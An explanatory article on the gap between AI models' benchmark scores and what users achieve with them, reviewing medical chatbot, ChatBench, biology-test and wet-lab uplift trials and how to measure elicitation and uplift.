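# Realized versus potential capability: how much of an AI model's ability its users draw out

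## What a model can do and what its users get from it

An AI language model working alone correctly answered 60.5% of the questions on LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test about practical biology research. People with little or no laboratory experience who could consult several of the leading models of mid-2025 answered 42.2% correctly (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

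Developers commonly test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by giving them questions and grading the answers. A person using a model also has to decide what to ask, choose which answer to believe, and notice when something is wrong. A hospital choosing a tool, or a government assessing whether a chatbot could help an amateur build a weapon, needs to know what people will accomplish with the model, and test scores are only indirect evidence of that.

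In an invented example, a person with a search engine but no AI model scores 10% on a test. With both, the same person scores 30%. Testers who give the questions directly to the model get 60%, and after weeks of work on prompts and tools they get 80%.

The 60% is the *model-alone score*, the model's score when testers give it the task with no user in between. The 30% is *realized capability*, the performance a given group of people reaches with the model. *Elicitation* is the work that raised the score from 60% to 80%, which can involve prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computation or further training. The 20 points gained are the *elicitation gap*. *Potential capability* is the best performance the model could give with any practicable method of use. Nobody observes it directly, so the testers know only that it is at least 80%. *Uplift* is how much better people do with the model than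 with other resources such as the internet, which in the example is the rise from 10% to 30%.

### Three distances

The 50-point gap between the best elicited score and the person's result is made up of two separate gaps. Discussions of AI risk often add a third, between a right answer on a screen and a job done in the world, which the test did not measure.

Testers can raise a model's measured capability without any change in how people use it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case from that year involving GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long obsolete. In a published cybersecurity benchmark, the model exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory. Another team then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and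 a procedure for working through a task. Its success rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several, so the original 5% had greatly understated what the model could do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a capability claim describes only a testing configuration if it omits how the testers elicited the capability.

If a model scores 60 alone and people using it score 30, the model is the same in both cases, and the loss happens between the model and the person. On a molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues recorded 49.2% for a model alone and 25.3% for novices using models, about half the model's score. They suspect that their participants used the models suboptimally, though users may lose correct answers at several points, from asking a question badly to distrusting a correct reply. Members of the public seeking medical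 advice from a model have shown an even wider gap.

Help that improves answers on screen may not improve physical work as much. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That summer Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a wet lab, a physical biology laboratory, for eight weeks. Access to models of that generation, including o3, made no significant difference to how many finished the core sequence of tasks. In the invented example, suppose that 6 in 100 people complete the job in the laboratory with the model and 4 in 100 without it. The uplift there is 2 percentage points, compared with 20 on screen.

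Different changes affect each distance. A new scaffold may raise the model's score from 60 to 80 but leave the user's at 30 if the user never gets the scaffold. Training in how to use the model may raise the user's score from 30 to 50 without improving poor pipetting technique. A disappointing laboratory result is therefore hard to interpret by itself. METR describes a trial of this kind as measuring a model's maximum capability combined with the participants' ability to use it, and a low score could come from either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, therefore asks evaluators to separately measure finding information, planning an experiment, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. It also warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratories.

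### Measuring uplift and the share realized

The same four numbers yield several measures.

| Measure | In the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 30 − 10 = 20 points | How many more tasks in a hundred come out right because of the model? |
| Ratio | 30 ÷ 10 = 3 | By what factor does the success rate rise? |
| Odds ratio | (30/70) ÷ (10/90) ≈ 3.9 | By what factor do the odds of success rise? |
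| Share of the model-alone score | 30 ÷ 60 = 50% | How far does the model's own score overstate what users reach? |
| Share of the available gain | (30 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) ≈ 29% | How much of the improvement on offer do users collect? |

Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without. However, the interval they give for that figure is for an odds ratio, and the accuracy they report rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a ratio of about 3.4. The effect is still large, but smaller than the headline figure. Odds are successes divided by failures, and statistical models often produce odds ratios because they are mathematically convenient. Readers tend to mistake them for plain ratios. The two are nearly equal when success is rare, but they diverge quickly as it becomes common. For example, a rise from 50% to 90% is a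 ratio of 1.8 and an odds ratio of 9.

Ratios and differences can also rank users in opposite orders. A user whose chance of success rises from 1% to 3% has tripled it but gained only 2 percentage points, while one who goes from 50% to 70% has gained 20 points but multiplied their chance by only 1.4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* applies this to states and well-funded groups, which may get little relative uplift because they start from a high baseline, though a modest gain for them could matter more in absolute terms.

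The share of the model-alone score doesn't account for how well the person does without the model. If the person had scored 30% with the search engine alone, they would still count as realizing half of what the model can do, even though the model had contributed nothing. The last row corrects for this by subtracting the starting score.

All of these except the share of the model-alone score depend on what the people without the model were allowed to use. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the gain over public tools alone. (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.) In the study, non-experts wrote attack plans with and without a model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which were which. Some model-assisted plans earned ratings equivalent to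 an expert's instruction, but the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. A good plan written with a model is evidence of uplift only if plans written without the model are known to be worse. The study also separates help with writing a plan from scratch from help with revising an existing one, since a model might be useful for one and not the other.

The meaning of "uplift" depends on what the model is compared with. A 20-person trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared the Beam model with another model, Kimi K3, to help judge whether releasing Beam would add to what is already available. Such a comparison can suggest an answer to that question, but it can't by itself show how far either model improves on a search engine, so the report's conclusion that neither offers novices material uplift needs other support. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized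 Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that leading organisations use "uplift" in contradictory ways. OpenAI, for example, sometimes uses it for the improvement of one model version over another. The paper prefers "treatment effect", because "uplift" presupposes that the model helps. The objection is fair, since the difference in the table can be zero or negative. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) sees a deeper problem, which is that the concept is unclear until someone specifies an actor, with motives and resources.

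### Why potential capability has a floor and no measured ceiling

When a model completes a task, it shows that it has the ability. When it fails, either it lacks the ability or the testers used the wrong approach, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell which. The model might succeed with more training, a different scaffold or an untried way of interacting with it. Test scores therefore give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

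Testers still have to decide when to stop trying to raise a model's score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims for the score testers could reach with about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would put in. It also concedes that some further improvement will always be possible and that there is no clear limit on how much elicitation testers should do.

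Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats a capability evaluation as a number meant to be an upper bound on the scores particular models will achieve. Whether the elicitation was good enough for that is, according to the paper, a messy empirical question. Barnett and Thiergart disagree with this less than they seem to. They accept that testers could in principle assess misuse of a current model, provided the testers are better than the attackers at getting results out of it. Testers may, for instance, have a version without safety training, or the means to train the model further on the dangerous task, but they lose that advantage if someone steals the model. Testers can therefore argue for a forecast that no likely attacker will get the model to score above 80%, but the tests do not establish the stronger claim that the model is incapable of a higher score.

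This affects the last row of the table, where 80% is a lower bound on potential capability. The user is therefore capturing at most 29% of that capability. If better elicitation raised the score to 90%, the user's share would fall to 25%, and at a perfect score it would be 22%.

A person with a model can also beat the model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Zhang and colleagues report 27.8% for novices with models, against 21.1% for the best single model and 10.7% for the average one. This may be because the models answered without worked examples, while the people had up to four hours, several models to compare and the internet. The evidence is thin, however. The study used 18 of these questions with one participant for each, so 27.8% corresponds to five right answers, and the lead over the best model is little more than one question. A few participants also found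 the questions posted online, and the researchers ended that part of the study early.

If such a result holds up, it raises the lower bound on potential capability, because working with a person is one practical way to use a model. If a user in the invented example reached 85%, the best score found would be 85%. But we would first need to know the user's score without the model, since an expert who gets 85% with it and 84% without it has shown very little about the model.

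### Reading a trial

People who choose to use a model may be more motivated or skilled than people who don't, so comparing the two groups can credit the model with results that came from the users' own effort or skill. A randomized trial assigns access at random, so apart from access, the groups differ only by chance. The people without access are the control group, and the 10% in the example comes from them.

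A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate is because of chance. A 95% interval gives a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data; if researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. Suppose the invented study has 50 people in each group, and that 5 succeed without the model and 15 with it. The ratio of the success rates is 3, with an interval of roughly 1.2 to 7.6. With 10 people in each group and the same success rates, the usual approximation gives an interval of about 0.4 to 24. This wider interval includes 1, which means no effect, so the smaller study can't rule out either a harmful model or an enormously helpful one.

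In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 people with models finished the core sequence, as did 5 of the 76 without. Hong and colleagues give a ratio of 0.79 with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The trial found no significant difference, but its power, the chance of detecting a real effect, was low. The researchers calculated it at about 36% for an odds ratio of 2. They had expected many more people to finish.

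Trials usually report the average effect of offering people a model, whether or not they use it. If half of them never open it, an average gain of 20 points implies a gain of 40 points among those who do, assuming the offer alone has no effect on the rest. Averages can also obscure differences in skill. A group of 100 people could average 30% because each person answers 30% of the questions correctly, or because 30 people answer every question correctly and the other 70 answer none correctly.

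## The model alone against people using it

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK read descriptions of patients and tried to work out what was wrong and how urgently each patient needed care. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave about three quarters of them a chatbot. They told the rest to use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Given the same descriptions directly, the models behind the chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than people without them.

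Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which range from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They revised each one until they all agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they thought plausible. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the combined list. The researchers assigned people at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or the control group, and collected 600 responses from each group.

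The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using models, with an interval from 1.45 to 2.13. If the model users succeeded 34.5% of the time, the control group succeeded about 48% of the time, and probably a little less, since 34.5% is the top of the users' range. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. People tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, with or without a model.

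On a web page about the trial, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off not using chatbots". The trial supports that for naming conditions, but it found no detectable difference in the choice of care, which matters more to a patient's safety. In a survey afterwards, participants who had used GPT-4o were still more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

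The 60-point gap on conditions may overstate how much worse the people did. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average and wrong guesses were not penalized, so a model that lists more conditions has more chances of a match. The gap was much smaller for level of care, where each scenario has only one right answer. It was at least 12 points on average and at least 20 for GPT-4o, but it was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

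### How much people gain on other questions

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found that people got a good deal more out of GPT-4o on school-style questions. The researchers took 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose scores developers routinely report, and had people answer them by talking to a chatbot. The main study used 650 paid online workers in the United States, who earned an extra ten cents for each correct answer. Each answered three questions unaided and nine with a chatbot running on either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. About half had to attempt each question themselves before opening the chatbot, and the others could use it immediately. The researchers also put every question to each model 50 times.

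The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The columns for people with a model cover the workers who went straight to the chatbot.

| Subject | Unaided (GPT-4o group) | With GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone | Unaided (Llama group) | With Llama | Llama alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78 | 92 | 99 | 81 | 86 | 88 |
| High-school maths | 41 | 70 | 85 | 45 | 62 | 64 |
| College maths | 28 | 52 | 73 | 40 | 46 | 41 |
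| Conceptual physics | 55 | 84 | 97 | 46 | 67 | 62 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 79 | 72 | 79 | 72 | 49 |

In high-school maths, people scored 41 alone and 70 with GPT-4o, while the model scored 85 by itself. If the model's own score is taken as the most people could have reached with its help, they achieved (70 − 41) ÷ (85 − 41), or about 66%, of the possible gain. The share was similar in elementary maths and physics and about 53% in college maths. People with Llama roughly matched the model's own score in maths and did somewhat better than it in physics, although the possible gain was smaller than with GPT-4o.

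The choice of model also made less difference to the scores of people using the models than to the scores of the models alone. GPT-4o alone beat Llama alone by 25 points on average. The gap was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among those who tried the question first. A company that could run Llama, the smaller model, cheaply on its own devices might reasonably decide that it was good enough.

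These workers had no search engine when they answered unaided, so their gains don't show how much a model adds beyond internet access. The novices in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues did have the internet, and models still more than tripled their accuracy.

Only ten of the study's 57 novices supplied the answers on six of its eight sets of tasks. These ten had studied subjects such as English, film and psychology, and over two months they alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did a single long coding task, either with or without models.

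On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts who had the internet but no models scored 22.2%. On questions about working with human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, and the experts scored 31.0%. But on the molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%, even though a model alone scored 49.2%.

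The models made no significant difference on one task, a long exercise in virology design, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the key published paper, so nobody had to find it. That would fit a pattern across the studies, in which a model's help depends a good deal on what people can do without it. Someone with a headache can look it up on the NHS website, while a novice trying to fix a failed virology experiment has few pages written at their level. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions and accept that the results might differ for rare ones.

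### Where right answers get lost

Bean and colleagues found that a relevant condition appeared in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. The average was about 69%, compared with 94.9% when the models read the whole scenario. The rate therefore fell roughly 26 points before the model gave a useful reply, and at least 34 more between the reply and the participant's final answer.

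To see how this happened, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information the model needed. Only seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in answer to the model's questions. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. Several people mainly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the range of useful replies. One deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions against it later.

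Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask so many questions. Bean and colleagues think a model advising patients will need to do the same. Two participants given the scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, each told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and the model correctly recommended emergency care. The other didn't mention this, and the model told them to lie down in a dark room. A doctor who heard the second description would surely have asked how the headache began.

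The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing information. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In one conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and then the Australian emergency line. Thirty conversations are too few to show how common any of these errors is.

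*ChatBench* isolates the loss more cleanly, because Chang and colleagues could select questions that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly all 50 times. They examined more than 300 conversations about these questions in which the user still ended up with the wrong answer. The model had given the correct answer in only 36% of them, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. The usual cause was how people asked the question. In 69% of these conversations, the first substantive message was not a close rewording of the original, and people often asked something related but ambiguous, for example by leaving out information that a maths problem needed. Another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations, so these percentages include any errors it made.

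In the medical trial, by contrast, at least half of the people who failed to name a relevant condition had seen one in the conversation. This follows because a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of participants named one. The two studies plausibly differ because a user only has to copy the answer once a model has stated it for a multiple-choice question, whereas the medical replies often mixed good suggestions with bad ones.

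Chang and colleagues also disabled copy-and-paste, so people had to type their questions. They wanted to imitate someone who has a question in their head, and they point out that pasting the question would have nearly reproduced the model-alone test. This is a reasonable way to study someone asking about a headache, but an office worker asking about a document, or a student with a problem sheet, can usually paste the whole text and would probably lose less of the model's ability than the workers in the study did.

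### Believing the model too little or too much

Researchers call it *under-reliance* when people reject or overlook correct help from a model. The medical trial has many apparent examples. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people chose only slightly better than they would have by picking from the model's suggestions at random.

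The scoring didn't penalize wrong guesses, so a participant who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have succeeded about 69% of the time, roughly twice as often as the real participants. A real patient would gain little from a list in which two out of three conditions were wrong. The participants struggled partly because they had no good way to tell which suggestions to believe. Two of them seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

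Zhang and colleagues suggest that their novices may have scored below the models partly because they relied on them too little. They report that 83.1% of participants with models tried to verify what the models told them, and that about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. They also associate greater deference to the models with better performance. But people may defer more when a model's answer is clear and easy to accept, in which case telling them to defer more on other questions might not help.

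That study's evidence on behaviour is also less reliable than its test scores. Language models did much of the labelling of participants' written comments, and some of the labels look wrong. For example, they record a refusal by a model for 22.1% of participants in the control condition, although that group had no model.

The novices' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. When novices with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for those without models. People who are wrong more than half the time when they feel certain will struggle to decide when to overrule a model.

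Whether people should accept a model's answers depends on the model and the question. Someone who typed the high-school maths questions into GPT-4o in full and accepted every answer could expect to score 85%, compared with the 70% that people achieved. Someone who did the same with Llama on the moral scenarios would score 49%. People scored 79% on those questions unaided and 72% with Llama, so they were right to ignore many of its answers.

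The workers who first answered by themselves corrected 54% of their wrong answers after consulting a model, but changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. For these workers, consulting the model was usually worthwhile.

Some groups defer too much to the model. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a pilot trial in which teams of students handled simulated emergencies. Using a model made the teams neither faster nor more accurate, and in 3 of the 18 scenarios every team with the model chose a wrong answer. Teams with the model talked less among themselves and frequently left decisions to it. The researchers suspect that poor prompts and over-reliance contributed to the errors, though they did not formally measure prompt quality. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, however, students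 got 77.5% of diagnoses right with a model and 32.4% without one.

### Predicting what users will achieve

Developers would like to predict from a model's test scores where it will help people most. Chang and colleagues compared the model's accuracy on each question with how much people improved on that question when they used it. The correlation was 0.26 for people who went straight to the chatbot and 0.27 for people who tried the question first. In both groups, a straight-line prediction from the model's accuracy accounts for only about 7% of the variation in improvement between questions.

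One reason is that people can't improve much on a question they already get right, however good the model is. Another is noise, because only a handful of people answered each question with each model, and the improvement is the difference between two imprecise scores.

Noise is only part of the explanation, though. Chang and colleagues checked its effect on a related comparison, the correlation between a model's accuracy alone and people's accuracy with it. This correlation was about 0.45, but it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if the two accuracies had really been the same and differed only through chance in who answered. A formula that combined the model's score with people's unaided score reached a correlation of only 0.55 for workers who tried the question first and 0.63 for those who did not.

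Scores on medical exam questions predicted the results of the patient trial no better. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, that covered the same conditions as their scenarios. The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

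Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using a second model to play the user. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and to consult each of the three models about the ten scenarios. Across 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the figures for real people.

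The simulated patients were also much too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. In scenarios where simulated patients chose the right care 10 percentage points more often, people did so only about 2 to 3 points more often. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' success. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they give no reason to trust the simulation as a substitute for the trial.

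Chang and colleagues had more success after training their simulated user on real conversations. Before training, it made too few of the mistakes that people make and overestimated how well they would do. After training on conversations about 60% of the questions, it predicted people's accuracy on the remaining questions with a correlation of 0.63 for GPT-4o, up from 0.41, and 0.65 for Llama, up from 0.39. But Llama's own score on those questions already correlated with people's accuracy at 0.61, so the simulation added little for that model. The remaining questions also came from the same five subjects as the training questions. A developer who wanted simulated patients would probably have to collect conversations with real patients first.

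### When people beat the model

The biology study has one exception to the general pattern. Novices beat the best single model on Humanity's Last Exam, with five right answers out of 18. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended questions.

Someone with the best model's 21.1% chance of answering each question correctly would get five or more right by luck about one time in three. If even one of the five was a question that some novices found posted online, the novices and the best model would be practically level. To test whether the conversation itself helped, researchers would have to give the model the same internet access and time as the novices, and use questions that nobody could look up.

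On the human pathogen questions, the novices also scored slightly higher, at 41.3% against an average of 41.1% for several models. They matched a typical model, but this doesn't show that they added anything to the best one.

*ChatBench* offers better evidence that people can improve on a model, at least a weak one. People using Llama scored higher than Llama alone on 44% of the questions and lower on 39%. For GPT-4o the figures were 15% and 57%. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model almost always got wrong by itself but that a person using it got right. In nearly half of these conversations the model gave the right answer, which suggests that the person's way of asking drew out something that the standard question had not. In about 10% of them the model started with a wrong answer or no clear answer and improved as the conversation went on. In the rest, the person may have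 known better than the model, though some must have guessed correctly from the four options.

Non-experts can sometimes correct a model, even in medicine. In one conversation from the medical trial, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, but the participant steered the conversation back and reached a correct conclusion.

### Plain prompts and older models

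All these comparisons depend on how the researchers questioned the model when it worked alone. In the medical trial and on most of the biology tests, they asked the question without giving worked examples or searching for the best prompt. Stronger elicitation might have raised the model's scores, so the gap between people using the model and its potential capability could be larger than these studies measured.

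*ChatBench* shows how much the form of the question can affect a model's score. GPT-4o scored 49% on high-school maths when it saw five worked examples and had to reply with a single letter, and 85% when it could answer the same questions freely. People using GPT-4o scored 70%, which is 21 points above the first score and 15 points below the second.

The choice of model can also distort the comparison. The model-alone scores that Zhang and colleagues report for the molecular biology test and LAB-Bench appear to come from whichever model did best on each. The novices had no answer key, so they could not know which model that was. Some of their shortfall may come from picking a weaker model, or from believing the wrong one when two models disagreed.

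People could also score higher than they did in these studies. Participants in the medical trial were paid £2.25 to imagine that they were ill, and the people who answered the written biology questions were mostly staff on an hourly wage, with no bonus for correct answers. Someone with a real stake in the answer might try harder, though a frightened patient might describe their symptoms less clearly than a participant reading them from a screen.

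The models in these studies are now old. The medical trial and *ChatBench* used models from 2024, and the strongest ones in the biology study, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, date from the first half of 2025. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms or at making clear which suggestion to take seriously. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit or the gap would just grow.

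The question has become more pressing as more people ask chatbots about their health. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of a patient's condition, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. It also cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, on written cases. The product recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of the non-urgent cases that people could have managed at home.

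Those figures may partly reflect how the researchers presented the cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes that argument about tests of consumer health AI, but it had no human participants, so it can't show what patients would do with the replies. Trials of 2026 models with members of the public are hard to find. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since paying the original trial's 1,298 participants £2.25 each came to about £2,900.

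## Novices in the laboratory

The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues only had to write down answers. Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at a nonprofit called Active Site, ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices had to do the work by hand in a laboratory. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

The participants came from the Boston area and had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Half had a background in a biological subject, so many probably knew some of the theory. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions, five days a week, and participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus on completion.

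Together, the five tasks modelled how a virus is made from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and producing a virus, in this case one that does not cause disease. The other two were a warm-up exercise in pipetting and a later task that involved measuring RNA. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, or which supplies to choose. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. Nobody taught them any laboratory skills other than safety. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used a model.

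Everyone could use search engines, YouTube and published papers, and could read online forums but not post on them. The 77 people in the model group could also use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. GPT-5 came out when less than a third of the sessions were left. Firewalls blocked chatbots and search engines' AI summaries for the internet group. Four of the 76 people in that group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

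The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters developers put around a model to block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain why the models helped so little.

### Results on each task

The completion rates in the table come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, and the ratios are those Hong and colleagues calculated.

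| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a lead that chance would produce about 6% of the time if the models had made no difference. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, that lead was larger, at 80% to 63%, and significant. This comparison excludes people who dropped out, which can bias a result, although each group lost about a dozen.

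The cell culture result calls for caution for two other reasons. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and so reaches significance more easily. They also tested each task separately without adjusting for the number of tests, which raises the odds that at least one result will appear significant by chance. But the model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and its median number of attempts was three instead of four. Together, these results make a modest benefit on this task fairly likely.

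Completion rates miss the progress of someone who got most of the way through a task. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead on 21 of them, and fell behind only at the final step of cloning, which 12 people with models and 14 without completed. (Active Site counts 16 steps out of 17, apparently because it divides the tasks differently.)

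A lead on 21 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. A group that gets more people started will therefore tend to stay ahead for several steps. To avoid counting the same progress repeatedly, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to the furthest step each person reached. The estimated probability that AI models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

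The researchers combined the results from all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the calculation's assumptions are right. For completing the whole core sequence, the same method gave 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

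These pooled figures are probably the best summary of the trial, because they use far more of the data than an analysis of only the nine people who finished everything. However, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished. The analysis also assumes that results on one task are somewhat informative about the others, but an advantage in keeping cells alive may be a poor guide to an advantage in assembling DNA.

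### What the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues had predicted from pilot work that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large.

The researchers had assumed that 53% of the internet group would succeed at cell culture, which was nearly right, although the paper describes success at this task as much higher than anticipated. They had expected 58.5% of the internet group and 85.5% of the model group to succeed at cloning, but fewer than one in five did so in either group. Success at virus production was also far below their predictions.

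The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. The original prediction also amounted to roughly a tripling of the odds, but an improvement of that relative size became harder to detect because fewer people succeeded than expected.

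If one more person with a model had finished, the ratio of the completion rates would have been 0.99 instead of 0.79. With two more, it would have been 1.18.

The few participants who completed all three core tasks were also not typical. If success at each task had been independent, about 2% of the model group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual rates were several times higher, partly because people had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and probably also because some people were good at all three tasks. The main result therefore depends heavily on how many unusually capable people were in each group, and random assignment can't guarantee an even split of so few.

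The trial makes a very large effect unlikely. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better, so the 21.6-point improvement that the researchers planned for is well outside it. This is clear evidence that models in mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. They may still have doubled a small chance of success, because a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would be a gain of 6.6 points, which is just inside the interval.

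We also can't infer from the trial how often a real attempt would succeed. The researchers made success easier by supplying a fully equipped laboratory, not requiring participants to obtain materials, and simplifying some of the tasks. But participants worked alone for only four hours a day, couldn't ask another person for technical help, and had to agree not to study the techniques at home. A determined person outside the trial wouldn't face these limits.

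### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to find out what people expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks.

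| Forecasters | Internet only | With models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual completion rates, mostly because they overestimated what novices could do in eight weeks, with or without a model. They expected a smaller benefit from models than forecasters overall did. People who have worked in a laboratory for years may have forgotten how hard it was to begin. But there were only 17 virologists, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between groups of forecasters are noisy.

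A surprising result from a small trial is a reason to change one's mind somewhat, and the forecasters seem to have done that. In a second survey, 65 of them re-estimated the risk that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it.

### The user, the model and the hands

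The models available to these novices had outscored experts on written biology tests, but that ability did not fully carry over to the novices' laboratory work. People may have used the models badly, the models may have given bad advice, or people may have failed to carry out good advice. Practice could fix poor use and a newer model could fix bad advice, but neither would do much for people who know what to do but lack the manual skill to do it.

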